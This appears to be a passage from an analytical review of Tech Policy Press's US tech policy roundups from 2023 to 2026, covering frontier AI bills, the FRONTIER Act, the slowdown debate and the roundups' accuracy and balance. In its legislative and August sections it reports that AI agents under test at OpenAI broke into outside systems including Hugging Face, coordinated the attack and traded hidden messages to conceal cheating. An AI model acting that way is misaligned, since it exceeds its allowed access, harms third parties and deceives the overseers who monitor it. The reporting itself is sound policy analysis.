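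By August the White House had reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, and did not plan to publish it. Lau and colleagues relied on press reports for its contents. The framework covers only models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks makes them a national security risk, and asks their developers for up to 30 days of access before release. It exempts open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), however capable, including Chinese ones. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to clarify its approach. Because the rules were secret and the June controls were recent, companies could not be sure what would happen if they declined to take part.

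Anthropic won its San Francisco case that month. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and that the Pentagon had no legal authority for its action. The Washington case was still undecided. In October Anthropic warned prospective investors that the dispute could damage its reputation whichever side won.

### Safety rules for frontier models

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Amodei proposed making independent testing mandatory and allowing governments to block dangerous models.

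In July OpenAI admitted that an AI agent it was testing had broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and the incident led to new bills and investigations. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) covered three of the bills:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off.
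- The Secure AI Development Act, from Democratic senator Mark Warner, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members, would "provide for Federal oversight" of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The roundup's bill list gives no details of that oversight.

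More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a petition that month asking the government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but Bernie Sanders called for one in August in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Alabama's attorney general, a Republican, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety failures had broken the state's consumer protection law.

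The debate about slowing AI development became the main topic of Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its systems. Altman agreed to match this. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons.

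A voluntary slowdown also carried a legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that competitors violate antitrust law if they agree to slow down. Members of both parties had introduced a bill in July on how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about frontier risks.

Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, but on the 29th he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The promises were more specific than those seven companies made to Biden in 2023, but still voluntary. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. California went ahead with laws on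 certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

Anthropic then wrote a bill of its own and showed it to a few congressional offices in October. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), which drew on a copy obtained by Politico, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine frontier models and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk. The department could go to a federal court to have a model blocked, but only if two conditions were met:

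- The model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.
- The cause would be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53. AI safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, warned that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. The criticism had some merit because Anthropic had supported increasingly strict state bills and funded a group that campaigned against preemption. Amodei's June proposal had also covered self-improving AI, which the draft does not list as a cause of harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

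Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the midterm elections on 3 November, and will control both chambers from January 2027. The July bills will lapse by then unless Congress passes them. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto by Trump.

Lau and colleagues thought voters had apparently given Congress a mandate to act on AI. They cited an NBC exit poll in which, according to Hendrix's *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many voters cared about the safety of frontier models. Data centres were prominent in the campaign, and Marwick's *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026) names two winners of major upsets who had proposed a moratorium on building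 them. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, did call for a federal agency to regulate frontier models.

Democrats had not agreed by 1 December on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders opposed one because it would take over part of their work. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the party leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea. Lau and colleagues thought states might move faster than Congress, since Democrats had gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

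## How do the roundups describe AI risk, and how far can they be relied on?

In 2023 the roundups described AI mainly as a threat to fairness, privacy and public trust. In 2026 they focused on cyberattacks, national security and the loss of human control over AI systems. Most of this change reflects events. The roundups are a largely dependable record of what happened each month, but their bill lists give little detail about what the bills would do. The authors also sometimes state contested judgements as fact.

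### From bias to loss of control

In January 2023 Patlan and colleagues wrote that NIST's framework was meant to promote the "trustworthiness and security of AI systems", and cited a Republican committee chairman who liked its emphasis on transparency, privacy and reliability. In April they covered the NTIA's search for ways to create "earned trust in AI systems" and a joint statement in which four agencies promised to protect people's rights when companies use automated systems. In that month's AI poll, 71 percent of respondents opposed letting AI make the final decision in hiring. Most of these concerns are about harm that a system does to one person at a time, such as unfairly rejecting a job applicant.

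By July 2026 Lau and colleagues were writing about "security risks from frontier systems". In August they led their AI coverage with the government's framework for reviewing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and included a short item on a White House effort to prevent people from engineering pathogens with AI. In September they wrote that attention to cybersecurity had "evolved this month into concerns about loss of human control over AI systems".

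The roundups still cover the older concerns, but less prominently. In May 2023, the main AI topic was how agencies applied existing law, including civil rights law, to AI. The August 2026 roundup reported only in a short item that the Federal Trade Commission would stop bringing discrimination claims without proof of intent, although the authors noted that this weakens a way of challenging biased AI. Privacy was still a main topic that month, but the coverage concerned data gathering by federal agencies.

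The editions differ most in their coverage of proposals to slow AI development. The April 2023 edition covered the pause letter in 25 words of its introduction. The September 2026 edition opened with the slowdown debate and has a paragraph of about 150 words on what company leaders and their opponents did about it.

There was much more for a policy roundup to report in 2026 than in 2023. The 2023 letter led to no new rule or pause, while the debate of September 2026 led to a halt in training at OpenAI, a lawsuit and a White House accord. The roundups also didn't put AI risk first every month. The August edition opened with Meta's settlement, and the November edition opened with the elections and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive.

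The August roundup is better evidence that the series doesn't deliberately emphasise loss of control. That month, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their review of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. The review found that about 700 AI agents had coordinated the attack over seven days and traded hidden messages to conceal their cheating. This could have been the lead story, but it appeared as a short item under industry news.

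The 2023 coverage also reflected the authors' choices. They quoted supporters and opponents of many smaller proposals, but neither side on the pause. Tech Policy Press's editors have since joined the byline, so new authors may explain some of the difference between the 2023 roundups and later ones.

### Whose judgement is it?

The roundups usually use other people's words to describe the gravest risks. In the October 2026 edition, for example, Lau and colleagues quote the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from Anthropic's warning to prospective investors about its own technology.

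The roundups are freer with their own judgements about politics. In May 2025 Lau and colleagues called the moratorium on state AI laws a "controversial provision". This description is easy to defend, since they also reported the moratorium's one-vote margin in the House and the arguments on both sides. The same edition covered the dismissal of the head of the Copyright Office, a day after the office published a report questioning AI companies' use of copyrighted works. Lau and colleagues attributed the allegation of a political motive to critics, but concluded in their own voice that the moratorium and the copyright dispute "reflect a continued push by the administration to protect industry interests". They cited no one for this conclusion, and the moratorium had come from House Republicans rather than the administration.

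The roundups' uses of the word "unprecedented" each need checking. In June 2026 Lau and colleagues described an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI". That is reasonable as a description of the whole month, because the government had used export controls to force a company to withdraw two models. Their similar claim about the 2 June executive order alone is doubtful, given what Biden's order had required. In July they also called the Hugging Face breach unprecedented, but a month later they wrote more carefully that it was "reportedly" the first cyberattack by an AI acting without human direction.

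In September and October, the roundups described the White House's approach as "self-policing". That is a fair description of enforcement, since the companies' promises were voluntary, but a less fair one of the accord's contents, which included outside auditors and an independent committee.

### How many of the bills concern frontier safety?

The August 2026 edition lists fifteen bills. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

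| Subject | What the bills concern | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Children | AI toys, online safety, chatbots, privacy, parental consent for social media | 5 |
| Work, education and immigration | AI in classrooms, a tax on AI use, visas for skilled workers | 3 |
| Foreign rivals | Extraction of US models' technical features, China's AI power | 2 |
| The AI industry | American open models, the market for memory technology | 2 |
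| Documentation and assessment | "Functional bills of materials", assessments by NIST | 2 |
| Finance | AI duties for a council of financial regulators | 1 |

None of the bills plainly concerns the safety of frontier models. The closest is H.R. 10180, which would authorise "certain assessments" by NIST's director and set requirements for some agreements on AI. It would qualify if those assessments are safety tests of frontier models. All four bills that had advanced were about children.

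Five of the 37 entries in the July list concern frontier safety: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secure AI Development Act, the antitrust bill on sharing information about frontier risks, and a bill to create a nuclear evaluation programme for advanced AI. This suggests that the roundups don't neglect the subject. The other list has fewer such bills because Congress had introduced its main frontier bills a month earlier. Neither list comes with a rule for choosing bills, so the counts can't show what share of all new AI bills concerned frontier safety.

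### The FRONTIER Act in one sentence

The July entry for the FRONTIER Act gives the bill's number and sponsors and quotes its long title, which describes the purpose only as "Federal oversight" of frontier AI. The quotation is accurate, but readers cannot tell from it what the bill would require, or of whom.

The bill's text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets duties according to the developer's size:

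- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess them at least every six months.

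These rules concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

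The entry also omits two of the bill's most consequential parts. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary lists California's SB 53 among the laws this provision targets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this preemption controversial in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

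The missing details would have helped readers follow the argument over Anthropic's draft bill in October, when safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two bills use almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and both would override SB 53. One clear difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order directly, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to ask a court for one.

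The June roundup described an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, including its audits, fines and preemption, so regular readers had some idea of the bill's contents. The July roundup explained the Kill Switch Act and Warner's bill under its main AI topic but included the FRONTIER Act only in its list. A plain description was available in a press release published 12 days earlier, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), in which the sponsors mentioned the audits, incident reports and national standard.

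Bill databases often quote long titles. LegiScan's *US HB9925*, for example, summarizes the FRONTIER Act with the same long title. Quoting them is quick and avoids misdescribing a bill, but some long titles are misleading without the details. The July roundup describes the Intelligent Arbitration Act as a bill to "permit the use of artificial intelligence in arbitration". According to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would require every party's written consent and prohibit the parties from using generative AI.

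### Errors and repetitions

The clearest factual error found is in the April 2023 edition, which names Bill Gates among the technology leaders who called for a six-month pause. Gates had rejected the idea in an interview on 4 April, his first public comments since the letter calling for the pause appeared. He argued that it would be better to focus on how to use AI well, and did not see how a pause could work globally, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023). Fortune covered his position the next day in Pringle's *'It won't solve the challenges'* (2023). The roundup came out four weeks later, on 2 May, and Gates still opposed a pause a week after its publication, according to Bove's *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (2023).

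The error matters because the authors named only two supporters. It made Microsoft's co-founder and Musk both appear to support the pause, when they disagreed about it. The 2023 year in review also gives the wrong month for the companies' voluntary commitments, but that error is less serious because it doesn't misstate anyone's position.

Other slips are minor. The June 2026 roundup misspells the name of Brett Guthrie, a House committee chairman, and leaves one bill's number blank.

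Repetition is more common. The August 2026 roundup lists TikTok's $400 million settlement over children's data twice in the court news, so its twenty short items cover only nineteen developments. The first item says that $100 million of the payment depends on a court ending an earlier order against the company. The second gives only the total and cites Politico. Meta's settlement also appears twice, in the introduction and in the court news.

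The July roundup covers the AI employees' petition twice, giving "more than 1,000" signatories in one place and "more than 1,100" in the other. Both figures can be true, but a reader could mistake the two items for two different petitions. Several people probably wrote items separately and no one compared them. Anyone counting developments from the roundups would therefore need to remove duplicates first.

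### Do the firm's clients influence the coverage?

Freedman Consulting works for foundations and nonprofits, some of which campaign on AI, so its staff could unintentionally favour their clients' views. The Leadership Conference's frequent appearances in the 2023 response sections give some support to this concern, as does the May 2025 coverage of the moratorium. In that coverage, Lau and colleagues named seven civil society groups that opposed the moratorium but only one organisation that supported it, the R Street Institute. Some imbalance was fair, because opposition was broad and the Senate later removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

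The reading list that followed is harder to defend. Seven of its eight articles came from Tech Policy Press. At least five of the eight titles criticized the moratorium, and none supported it.

The 2026 news summaries are more balanced. In June, the main AI topic included the views of Amodei, Altman, the commerce secretary and Dean Ball, along with members of Congress. The only advocate quoted by name was Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The July edition had seven short items on industry and four on civil society. One item described the argument by more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, for keeping open-weight models available.

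Each edition also discloses beside the byline that the firm's authors work with "leading public interest foundations and nonprofits" on technology policy. The disclosure alerts readers to the possible conflict of interest but doesn't name the clients, so readers can't check whether an organisation quoted in a summary is paying the firm.

Links help readers check whether a statement is true. The October roundup linked to Anthropic's filing, the FRONTIER Act's page on Congress's website and the government's guidance on AI incidents. The sourcing is not always so careful. In November, a link for a New York Times investigation into chip exports led to Wccftech, a hardware news site. Even good links don't show readers whose views the roundups left out.

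### Comparison with other trackers

Two trackers are better guides to what AI bills contain. Steptoe sorts bills into four groups, including consumer protection and restrictions on developers, and describes their provisions in its own words. It says it covers selected topics, not every AI bill. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, uses five categories and is meant to be updated every two weeks. It summarises each bill and explains how the government would carry out, enforce and pay for it.

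The August roundup lists the CHATBOT Act without describing it, so a reader relying on the roundup alone could confuse it with another bill of the same name. American Action Forum explains that the bill in the roundup would require chatbot companies to set up family accounts for children under 13 and get a parent's consent for teenagers. Parents could limit how long their children use the chatbots and see their conversations, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the rules. The other CHATBOT Act, which Steptoe lists, is a House bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

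The roundups can be better than other trackers on a bill's progress. In June 2026 Lau and colleagues reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the NO FAKES Act on the 18th. Steptoe still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 3 August, perhaps because it doesn't record committee votes. It also gave the wrong Senate bill number. American Action Forum's status column links to the bills' text but doesn't show how far each bill has progressed.

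Tech Policy Press also publishes a roundup with a more transparent method. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) summarises a month of policy in the G20 countries from a database that readers can search and download. Every finding links to a database entry with the official government source, so readers can check the facts and see what was left out. Readers of the US roundup had a similar resource until Freedman Consulting stopped maintaining its tracker in 2023.

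However, bill trackers do not replace the roundups' news coverage. The export controls on Anthropic's models, the secret review framework and the Pentagon dispute all began in the executive branch rather than as bills. The roundups cover these events alongside the bills and lawsuits that followed, and include the main reactions and links to further reporting.
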